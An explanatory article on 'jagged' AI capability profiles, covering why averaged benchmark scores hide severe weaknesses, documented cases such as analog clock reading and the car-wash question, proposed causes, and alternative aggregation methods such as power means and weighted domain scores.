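# Uneven AI capability profiles: what average benchmark scores miss and how to measure it

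## What a capability profile is and what a single score leaves out

A capability profile gives an AI system a separate score, with a margin of uncertainty, for each of several kinds of work. Most public comparisons of AI systems instead use a single number that averages many tests. The average can mislead because AI systems often perform at an expert level on one kind of task but fail at another that most people find easy. Researchers usually call such systems "jagged". A more literal term is "cross-faculty asymmetric", meaning that the system's abilities differ widely in level.

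In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler choosing between two AI systems gives each one 500 questions, 100 in each of five areas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task family | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a contract | 96 | 80 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 94 | 76 |
| Writing short programs | 97 | 79 |
| Recalling facts | 95 | 78 |
| Tracking stock as goods arrive and leave | 8 | 77 |
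| Average | 78 | 78 |

The systems have the same average score, but System A is clearly better in four of the five areas and close to useless in the fifth. When given a list of deliveries and withdrawals and asked what remains on the shelf, it is wrong more than nine times in ten. A wholesaler who saw only the average in the bottom row might choose it to manage a warehouse.

Each question in the test is an *item*, a question or job with a rule for marking the result. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items intended to measure some capability. The five areas are *task families*, groups of tasks that make very similar demands and that testers score together. The 78 is an *aggregate score*, one number that combines results from many tasks or benchmarks. Real aggregates can be far broader. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines thirty-nine benchmarks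 into a single score, according to its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

The five scores in a column become a capability profile once each has a margin of uncertainty. If the 100 stock items are a fair sample of such problems, System A's true success rate probably lies between 4% and 15%, so chance in the choice of items doesn't explain its failure. System B's scores run from 76 to 80, but with 100 items a score near 78 has a margin of about eight points either way, so these figures don't show that System B is better at contracts than at arithmetic.

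A *faculty*, such as memory, perception or reasoning, is broader than a task family. Testers cannot observe a faculty directly, so they have to infer it from performance on many tasks. The stock items call for reading, arithmetic and memory for facts that keep changing. System A reads and calculates well elsewhere, so memory may be the problem, but one task family is not enough to confirm this. Lists of faculties usually come from psychology. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that the leading cognitive frameworks have about ten to twenty top-level categories. They argue that using fewer could hide important peaks and dips within a category, while using many more makes the profile unwieldy.

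The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it works from) and runs its attempts. If the harness had let System A keep a running tally in a spreadsheet, its score might have been 90 instead of 8. A score therefore measures the model and harness together. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction between the "model layer" and the "system layer". Their proposal compares the bare model with unaided people, which they call a simplification because in practice both will have calculators and search engines.

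### Level, unevenness, stability and recovery

A single score merges three properties that can vary separately. *Level* is how well the system does overall. *Unevenness* is how much its performance varies from one task family to another. *Stability* is how consistent a result stays when testers repeat the run, reword the task or change the conditions.

Systems A and B have the same level, but System A is much more uneven. The standard deviation of the five scores, a common measure of spread, is 35 points for System A and 1.4 for System B. Systems can also have profiles with the same shape but different levels. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of several AI systems, with a 95% interval around every estimate. The profiles had broadly the same shape. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings),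 language and social cognition were among the strongest capabilities, while action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The profiles differed in overall level, and Google's two Gemini 3 models had the highest. A buyer who switched to the system with the best overall estimate would have got a more capable system with much the same relative weaknesses.

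Raw unevenness is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Perhaps the stock items were harder than the rest, and people would also have scored 8. Morris and colleagues therefore measure each score against human performance on the same task. They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern, whatever its overall level, and jagged only to the extent that its pattern departs from the human one. A system that was equally far below people at everything would have no jaggedness. Most writers on the subject use *jaggedness* in this sense, even when they don't spell it out.

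The table does not show how stable each system's results are. System B answered 80 of the 100 contract items correctly, but a single run cannot show whether it would get the same 80 right every time or has an 80% chance on each item in every run. After five runs, the consistent system would have 80 items with no errors, and the erratic one would have about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The wholesaler could learn which contracts to keep away from the consistent system, but not from the erratic one, which is equally likely to fail on any of them. Most benchmarks nonetheless report *accuracy*, the share of items that a system gets right. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of language models, objects that accuracy alone reveals nothing about how a system copes with small rewordings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes scoring people and AI systems faculty by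 faculty, warns that repeating the same task can produce "wildly different results", especially when the task is complex and has several steps.

Tasks with several steps also depend on a fourth property, *recovery*, which is the ability to complete a task correctly after an error or disturbance. A question with one short answer can't test recovery, because a wrong answer ends the item. Suppose two systems each have a 3% chance of an error at every step, so they would score the same on a benchmark of single steps. On twenty-step jobs where any uncorrected error ruins the result, a system that never notices its errors will finish about 54% of jobs correctly, while one that catches and repairs half of its errors will finish about 74%.

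*Cognitive Dark Matter*, a 2026 paper on abilities that current AI tests miss, notes that competent adults can make up for their weak areas, as when a procrastinating student works harder after a D on a midterm. People rely heavily on this kind of recovery. A weakness that a person knows about and works around does less damage than the same weakness in a system that doesn't adjust for it.

### Why one skill predicts another in people

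If a job applicant reads contracts well, writes good programs and does arithmetic easily, no employer would think to check whether she can keep count of boxes on a shelf. The employer's inference is reasonable, and a century of evidence supports part of it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (2021) ranks this pattern, called the *positive manifold*, among the best-established and most replicated findings in psychology. A single underlying dimension, the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Researchers still dispute what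 *g* is and whether it is anything more than a statistical summary, but inferring one skill from another requires only that the scores be correlated.

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and scores on both follow a bell curve. Someone two standard deviations above average on one test will, on average, be one standard deviation above average on the other. About 230 people in 10,000 score at least two standard deviations below average on any given test. Among people who scored two standard deviations above average on the related test, only about 3 in 10,000 do. So a person could have a profile like System A's, but this is rare enough that employers can usually ignore it.

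People's abilities are still uneven. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence across two meta-analyses, points out that tables of correlations between test items often contain low, zero and even negative values. A general factor that accounts for half the variation also leaves the other half unexplained. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, Buczylowska and Petermann (2018) gave 444 people aged 18 to 99 six tests of planning, word-finding, judgement and similar skills. The maximum discrepancy, the distance between a person's best and worst result, ranged from 0.47 to 5.20, so some participants performed at nearly the same level on all six tests while others varied widely.

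Human capability profiles are uneven too, but in familiar ways. We know from experience roughly which abilities go together, and nobody is surprised by a brilliant mathematician who cannot manage his diary. The same expectations fail with AI systems. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that current models lack several of the processes that underlie human performance, and that our intuitions about how their behaviour will carry over from one task to another are therefore "dramatically off the mark". The paper treats the kind of failure as a bigger problem than the number of failures.

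Benchmark scores also correlate across AI models, and more strongly than test scores do across people, which is awkward for this account. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Krakauer found that a single dimension captured 90% of the variation among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. On the face of it, a high score in one area should predict scores in other areas better for AI systems than for people.

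The way models are tested and developed may partly explain why their scores correlate so strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, also found a general factor stronger than the human one, but thought it plausible that similarities between the tests had inflated the figure. Krakauer adds that, unlike members of a natural population, each model is built to improve on its predecessors. Early models therefore do badly at everything and later ones do well at everything, which is enough to produce strong correlations in a collection that spans several years. The models also learn from overlapping text, and laboratories tune them towards benchmarks they already know. The correlations may be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the main dimension's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March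 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. However, the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

A more basic problem is that a correlation between two benchmarks shows whether models that do better on one also do better on the other, but not how well any of them does. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on contracts and 4, 6 and 8 on stock, the correlation is perfect, even though all three are hopeless at managing stock. This causes no trouble with human tests, because people are scored against other people, and an average human score on an everyday task means competence. A model with a high score on one benchmark is likely to rank high among models on the next, but it may still do far worse than any clerk. The correlations are therefore a sound basis for ranking models, but they are poor evidence that a model is competent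 at an untested task.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

People noticed that machine abilities were uneven before anyone called them jagged. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Researchers often repeat it, but Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, and when those tasks are ignored, the ones left are easy for one side and hard for the other, so the paradox looks like a law. The objection applies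 equally to jaggedness if the evidence for it is a collection of amusing mistakes. A capability profile partly guards against this, provided that its makers choose the task families before they see the results.

The term "jagged" comes from a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reported an experiment on management consultants. The paper described a frontier between tasks AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its ability. In the 2026 journal version, the frontier separates tasks where AI's help improves people's work from those where it makes their work worse. How AI affects people's work is related to how well it performs alone, but the two are different questions.

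"Jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, presented the phrase as his own on social media. One of his examples was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. According to *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants paper, replied with a link to it within three minutes, and Karpathy soon conceded that he might have come across it before. Karpathy also contrasted models with people, whose abilities, he wrote, are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. That claim is about how one person develops, and Spearman's correlations do not establish it because they compare different people at one time.

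By April 2026 The Indian Express could report "jagged intelligence" as the ordinary term among researchers, engineers and economists.

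## Documented cases of high scores and sharp failures

### Olympiad mathematics and analog clocks

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a prominent example of jagged intelligence. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model in March 2026 was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to the report's summary. The report's chart gives slightly different scores of 50.6% and 90.7%.

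ClockBench, a visual reasoning benchmark, has 180 clock designs and 720 questions. A model must first identify whether a clock shows a valid time and, if it does, report everything on the face, which may include seconds and the date. Other questions require it to add or subtract time, turn one hand by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people, so strict marking does not explain the models' low scores.

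Deep Think won the medal, but a different system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored highest at reading clocks, so these results don't show that any one system both performs at medal level and reads clocks poorly. Other Stanford HAI figures, in the table below, do show a similar contrast within the same system. MMMU consists of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables, so both tests in the table require a model to interpret images. The figures are percentages from early 2026, and a model's settings may differ between the two tests.

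| | MMMU | ClockBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9 | 8.9 |
| People | 88.6 (best expert) | 90.7 |

All four models score within five points of the best human expert on MMMU, but each reads less than a third of the clocks correctly. Their MMMU scores are also similar, spanning about four points, while their clock scores span 23 points.

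The top score on ClockBench, a test of clock reading, has risen from 13.3% to 50.6%. The Decoder reported the first figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the benchmark appeared in 2025. A later leaderboard listed the same model at 18.9%, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable, but that discrepancy is small compared with the overall rise.

Evidence on newer models is indirect. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that draws a clock showing a requested time. They checked the drawings with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small specialised program that only reads clocks. For quarter-hour times, the specialised program's reading matched the request in 78% of drawings, GPT-5.6's in 72% and Claude's in 63%. For other times, such as seven minutes past the hour, the specialised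 program still matched 78%, but GPT-5.6 fell to 51% and Claude to 47%. These percentages are not accuracy scores, because some drawings were wrong. But the specialised program's steady result suggests that the drawings were about equally good for both kinds of time, so the general models probably misread the less common times more often.

### Answering science questions and replicating papers

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions with very similar answer options. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 the best model answered 93% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But it also reports that leading models scored below 20% on replicating astrophysics research.

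That second result comes from *ReplicationBench* (2025), which splits published papers into tasks with help from their original authors. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself, has to reproduce the experimental set-up, derivations, data analysis and code. *ReplicationBench* grades both whether the agent followed the paper's methods and whether it got the right result.

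Stanford HAI gives no human score for ReplicationBench, so the gap between people and models is unknown. The nearest comparison is PaperArena, another test of research work, where the best agent scored 38.8% and PhD experts scored 83.5%.

This case is weaker evidence of uneven abilities than the clock case, because replicating a paper takes many more steps than answering a question, and uncorrected errors add up. A system that got 93% of steps right would finish only 23% of twenty-step jobs. A score under 20% could therefore reflect a missing skill or just accumulated small errors.

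The replication result is also from October 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. The *AstaBench update* (2026) from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, covers newer systems, including GPT-5.5, on more than 2,400 research problems. But it uses a different benchmark, so its results can't show whether replication has improved.

### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026 a social media user posted a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. On a single attempt, 42 said to walk. When Opper repeated the test, only five gave the right answer every time.

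*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to "salience bias", in which a conspicuous detail (the short distance) crowds out a requirement that nobody stated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance pulls on the answer. They took seven models whose internals are public and compared the probability that each would answer "walk" with the probability that it would answer "drive":

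*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "walk" than to "drive", and at a score of 4.9, "walk" is about 134 times as likely. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as it did for coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. If the purpose of the trip had determined the answer, the car wash score would have stayed on the driving side and barely changed with distance. Instead, the need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash at 10 metres. It first favoured driving at 5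 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still favour walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

GPT-OSS-120B answered the original question correctly, but its curve had the same shape. It favoured walking so weakly, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, that a small shift made it choose driving to the car wash at every distance. A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore poor evidence that a model took the car into account.

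Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices to separate understanding from a habit of caution. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact. For example, one pair changes the object to be moved from a couch to a lamp, so a vehicle is no longer needed. The researchers tested ten models as available in July 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of trials where it was necessary, but also in 31% of trials where it was not. Human raters chose it in 96% and 10% of trials, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate human performance because the researchers kept only the pairs on which raters largely agreed.

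The original weakness remained. When the hidden requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, the models recognised it in 73% of trials, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The ten models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the stronger Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so these results don't show how the newest systems would do.

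The failure also depends heavily on the prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model write down the situation and the task before it answers. With one version of this prompt, 17 of 20 answers were correct. In all 17, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it had described the task as getting the person there. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the short prompt alone. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed, but often didn't use it when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products. It was right in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and six of 20 with another.

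### The consultants experiment of 2023

The working paper that introduced the "jagged frontier" dealt with the related problem that people may not notice when an AI system has reached its limits. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

Some of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. The tasks concerned a new product for a shoe company and included suggesting ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing publicity material. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality.

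The rest worked on a business case that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The figures were misleading without details from the notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts.

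The experiment shows that the same tool can make skilled people better at one task and worse at another that looks like ordinary work for them. It is weaker evidence of how common such tasks are, because it included only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers chose because it was outside. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and the result is not evidence that a current model would fail the same case.

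### How fast a weakness can close

Some weaknesses shrink within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out for itself what to do. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

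That score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the harness. The 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, but the 99.9% may matter more to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software.

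OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes features of this kind in Codex, the company's coding tool. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex used to summarise earlier work, and each summary could omit a useful detail, such as why an attempted fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier messages. The description concerns Codex, so it doesn't prove that the same features produced the ARC-AGI-3 result.

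A list of AI weaknesses therefore needs dates and a description of the harness. But the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may have been unusually fast, because developers have a strong incentive to do well on a prominent public test. They have less incentive to fix a weakness that no benchmark measures. Even the car-wash problem, which was famous by the end of February, still affected several leading models in July.

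### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several causes, and the evidence for each comes from different cases.

One possible explanation is training on checkable rewards. Developers improve a model's reasoning by giving it many problems and rewarding answers that a program can confirm are right, which is easy in arithmetic and hard in business advice. If this matters, models should be better at finding answers than at work that is difficult to mark automatically. Mathematics offers some support. Stanford HAI reports that the best model scored 97% on recent contest problems in December 2025, while models remained well below people at writing rigorous proofs. On one set of olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 30%, although a specialised system called Aletheia reached 91.9%. Clock reading doesn't fit this explanation. It would be easy to reward, because a program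 can draw a clock and check the answer, but that helps only if developers include the task in training.

*Patchy training data* has better support in the case of clocks. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) noted that most image-and-text models' training data lacked clock-reading examples, at least where developers had published the details. Models also make the mistakes one would expect from skewed training images. Advertisements usually show watches set to 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to give this answer whatever the clock shows. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave it for 73% of real photographs of clocks, and GPT-5 for more than 20%.

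Adding data doesn't always solve the problem. Stanford HAI describes a study by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar designs but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty lies less in the data than in how models combine several visual clues. The result could also mean that 5,000 artificial clocks were too narrow a sample. The specialised reader that Güzelant and colleagues used, a fairly small network trained on both artificial and real clocks, read unusual times well, so a shortage of suitable data remains a plausible explanation.

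The third proposed cause is *encoding*, the form in which information reaches the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are often several letters long, so they have more trouble counting the letters in a word. Something similar may happen with angles. The clearest evidence comes from drawing clocks rather than reading them. Güzelant and colleagues found that an ordinary image generator almost never drew the requested time, and its success rate was still below 1% after further training on clock images with the time given in words. When they trained the same generator with the angles of the hands encoded as sines and cosines, it succeeded 63% to 78% of the time, depending on which program read the clocks. Encoding was not enough by itself, since success fell to about 20% when they left out a training step that helped the generator connect each angle with the right part of the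 picture.

A ClockBench leaderboard provides similar evidence. The "Instruct" version of Qwen 3-VL read 39.4% of the clocks correctly, but the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length in text before it answers, read only 14.4%. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, with 32.8% for its chat version and 11.1% at its high reasoning setting. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning about the picture itself rather than a description of it. These versions may differ in other ways, though, and GPT-5.4, which later led the leaderboard, also used a high reasoning setting.

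Finally, models may lack components that people have, such as lasting memory. *Cognitive Dark Matter* made this general argument, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate what better handling of past information might add. But missing memory can't explain a failure to read a single clock or answer a one-line question about a car wash. Jaggedness probably has several causes, and removing one will not make a system's abilities even.

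### Whether the cases are selected anecdotes

Narayanan objects that Moravec's paradox rests on selected examples, and the same objection could apply to these cases. People share a chatbot's mistakes and ignore the thousands of questions it answers correctly.

The car-wash question allows a direct test of this objection. Before writing their 100 pairs, Li and colleagues built a broader benchmark of 500 prompts. It matches four kinds of misleading cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of hidden requirement, in every combination that produced a natural situation. If the viral question were a fluke, models should do about as well on similar prompts as on anything else.

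Across 14 models, the average score on prompts with a hidden requirement was 84.2%, so the viral example gives an exaggerated impression of how often models fail. But the average was only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82–93% for the other kinds of requirement. The post drew attention to a real weakness, though it is narrower than a general lack of common sense.

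ClockBench is also more than an anecdote, because it has 180 clock designs and a human score. However, a large benchmark removes only one form of selection. Its questions may represent clocks fairly, but clocks became a research topic because models were bad at reading them. The business case in the consultants experiment was selected in a similar way, as was ARC-AGI-3 to some extent, since its designers wanted environments that people could solve and AI systems could not.

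These cases are good evidence that a system can have expert scores and still have a severe weakness. They cannot show what proportion of ordinary tasks would reveal such a weakness, and counting published examples would not be a sound way to estimate it. To estimate that proportion, researchers would need to choose a broad range of task families in advance, test the same systems on all of them, and report both successes and failures.

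## How an average hides a weak ability

Suppose testers score two systems on ten abilities. One gets 86% on all ten. The other gets 95% on nine and 5% on the tenth. Both average 86%, because the second system's nine-point leads on nine abilities add up to 81 points, which offsets its 81-point deficit on the tenth.

*Compensability* is the degree to which a strong score in one area can offset a weak score in another in an aggregate score. In an ordinary average, each point gained in one area offsets a point lost in another. Other averages allow less compensation, and a single formula covers the common ones.

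### Power means

The *power mean* of *n* scores, with exponent *p*, is

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The power mean raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root to return to the original scale. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product of all *n* scores. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

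| Exponent | Name | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 86% | 86% |
| 0.5 | | 86% | 81% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 86% | 71% |
| −0.5 | | 86% | 53% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 86% | 34% |
| −∞ | Minimum | 86% | 5% |

The exponent *p* determines how much a gain on one ability raises the mean compared with the same gain on another. For the uneven system, a small gain on the weak ability raises the mean (95/5)^(1−*p*) times as much as the same gain on a strong one. This ratio is 1 at *p* = 1, 19 at *p* = 0 and 361 at *p* = −1. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, improving the strong abilities sometimes cannot make up for a weak one. If the uneven system became perfect at its nine strong abilities, its arithmetic mean would rise to 90.5%, but its geometric mean would reach only 74% and its harmonic mean would still be 34%.

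The right exponent depends on the work. If each job needs one ability and all ten come up equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the system gets right, and the two systems are equally useful. If every job needs all ten abilities and failures are independent, that share is the product of the ten scores. The even system then completes 22% of jobs and the uneven one 3%, and the geometric mean ranks them correctly. The minimum suits a buyer who would reject a system for any serious weakness.

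### Ten domains and a zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with a well-educated adult and scores progress towards it with an arithmetic mean. The mean covers ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability, or domain, contributes 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. The framework specifies kinds of task, adapted from human tests, that anyone can give to a system and mark by hand.

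The table converts their results to a score out of 100 in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
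| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 57%, which is both the sum of its domain scores and the figure in the paper's abstract. Some later papers incorrectly give it as 58%.

Long-term memory storage means acquiring new information and keeping it, as when someone remembers the gist of a story or follows a colleague's preferences without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability, but under equal weights that could lower its overall score by at most ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the whole profile, which they describe as jagged, but a reader who sees only the overall score of 57% can't tell that GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage.

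The domain scores are also averages. GPT-5's speed score of 30 combines full marks on three skills (reading, writing and simple arithmetic) with zero on the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a pointer. A profile of ten domain scores can therefore hide weaknesses, just as a single overall score can.

### A stricter average, and how far to trust it

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the arithmetic mean lets strong domains hide the complete absence of an ability. He averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1, which amounts to measuring the area under the curve. For the uneven system above, this gives about 66%.

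Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, although the detailed scores in his appendix average 57%. Its power mean falls to 50% at an exponent of 0.5, 16% at 0, and almost 0% at −0.5 and −1. The area under the curve is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, which has an arithmetic mean of 27%.

The steep fall depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, or *floor*, of one millionth. His main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of 0.000001 on that scale would put GPT-5's geometric mean at about 10%. The 16% he reports fits a floor of one millionth of the full scale, or 0.0001%. His appendix also applies the floor this way.

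Recalculating the geometric means from the published domain scores shows how much the floor matters.

| Floor | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 4% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 45% | 18% |

GPT-5 gets 15% in the first row instead of 16%, probably because Fourati's total is a point higher. A floor of 1% raises its geometric mean from 15% to 39% without any change in what the model can do. A real improvement from zero to 1% in memory storage would have the same effect, although nobody using the model would notice the difference. Without the memory domain, the geometric mean of the other nine is 58%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the memory storage score, and the size of the fall depends on a constant that Fourati chose.

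Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence, but a floor that fit this description would be much higher. A system that fails all 100 items on a test could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Testers would need millions of items to detect a rate of one in a million.

With a floor of 1%, the area under the curve becomes about 36% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-4, compared with Fourati's 24% and 7%. GPT-5 still scores about three times as high, so his comparison between the two models depends less on the floor than either percentage does.

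Fourati also looks for support in other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. He argues that these results are much closer to 24% than to 58%. He similarly compares GPT-4's 7% with its score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult reasoning benchmark.

This is weak validation. The percentages measure different things, and a puzzle benchmark can be made harder or easier until its scores match almost any number. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't test long-term memory storage, the domain responsible for GPT-5's low result. A different floor or benchmark would have spoiled the match. In Fourati's second example, which applies his measure to 17 benchmark scores, Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, far above its 31% on ARC-AGI-2. It would be better evidence if his measure predicted many models' results on new tasks more accurately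 than the arithmetic mean did.

The 17 benchmarks show that the choice of mean can change a ranking. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, 58.2% to 56.5%, but Claude leads on the geometric mean, 42.3% to 39.7%. The reversal depends on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 only 3.5%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. This weakness matters to a company that wants a model to operate its software, but one that wants help with written reports could reasonably ignore it.

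### Giving important abilities more weight

Testers can also keep the arithmetic mean and give some domains more weight, instead of changing the exponent. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that equal weights are a strong claim, because they treat every ability as equally important. With equal weights, a zero for speed lowers the average as much as a zero for memory storage. But he points out that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a fast one that retains nothing cannot build on experience.

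Reynolds wants weights to reflect *centrality*, meaning how much the other abilities depend on a given one. Ideally, researchers would weaken one ability at a time and measure what else got worse. They can't ethically do this to people, and it is difficult with AI systems that they can test only from outside. As a starting point, he combines two sources:

*w*ᵢ = *λg*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*s*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of domain *i*, *g*ᵢ reflects how closely that ability tracks the general factor in human test results, and *s*ᵢ is a judgement about how far other abilities depend on it. Reynolds scales the *g*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ values so that each set adds up to 1. He varies *λ* from 0.6 to 0.9, so the human data always count for more than the judgement. He asks testers to report the resulting range next to the equal-weight score.

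His illustrative weights are meant to expose missing memory, but they make it less visible. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Memory storage, the ability he uses to make his case, gets only 7%, less than it would under equal weights. Applied to the published domain scores, these weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%.

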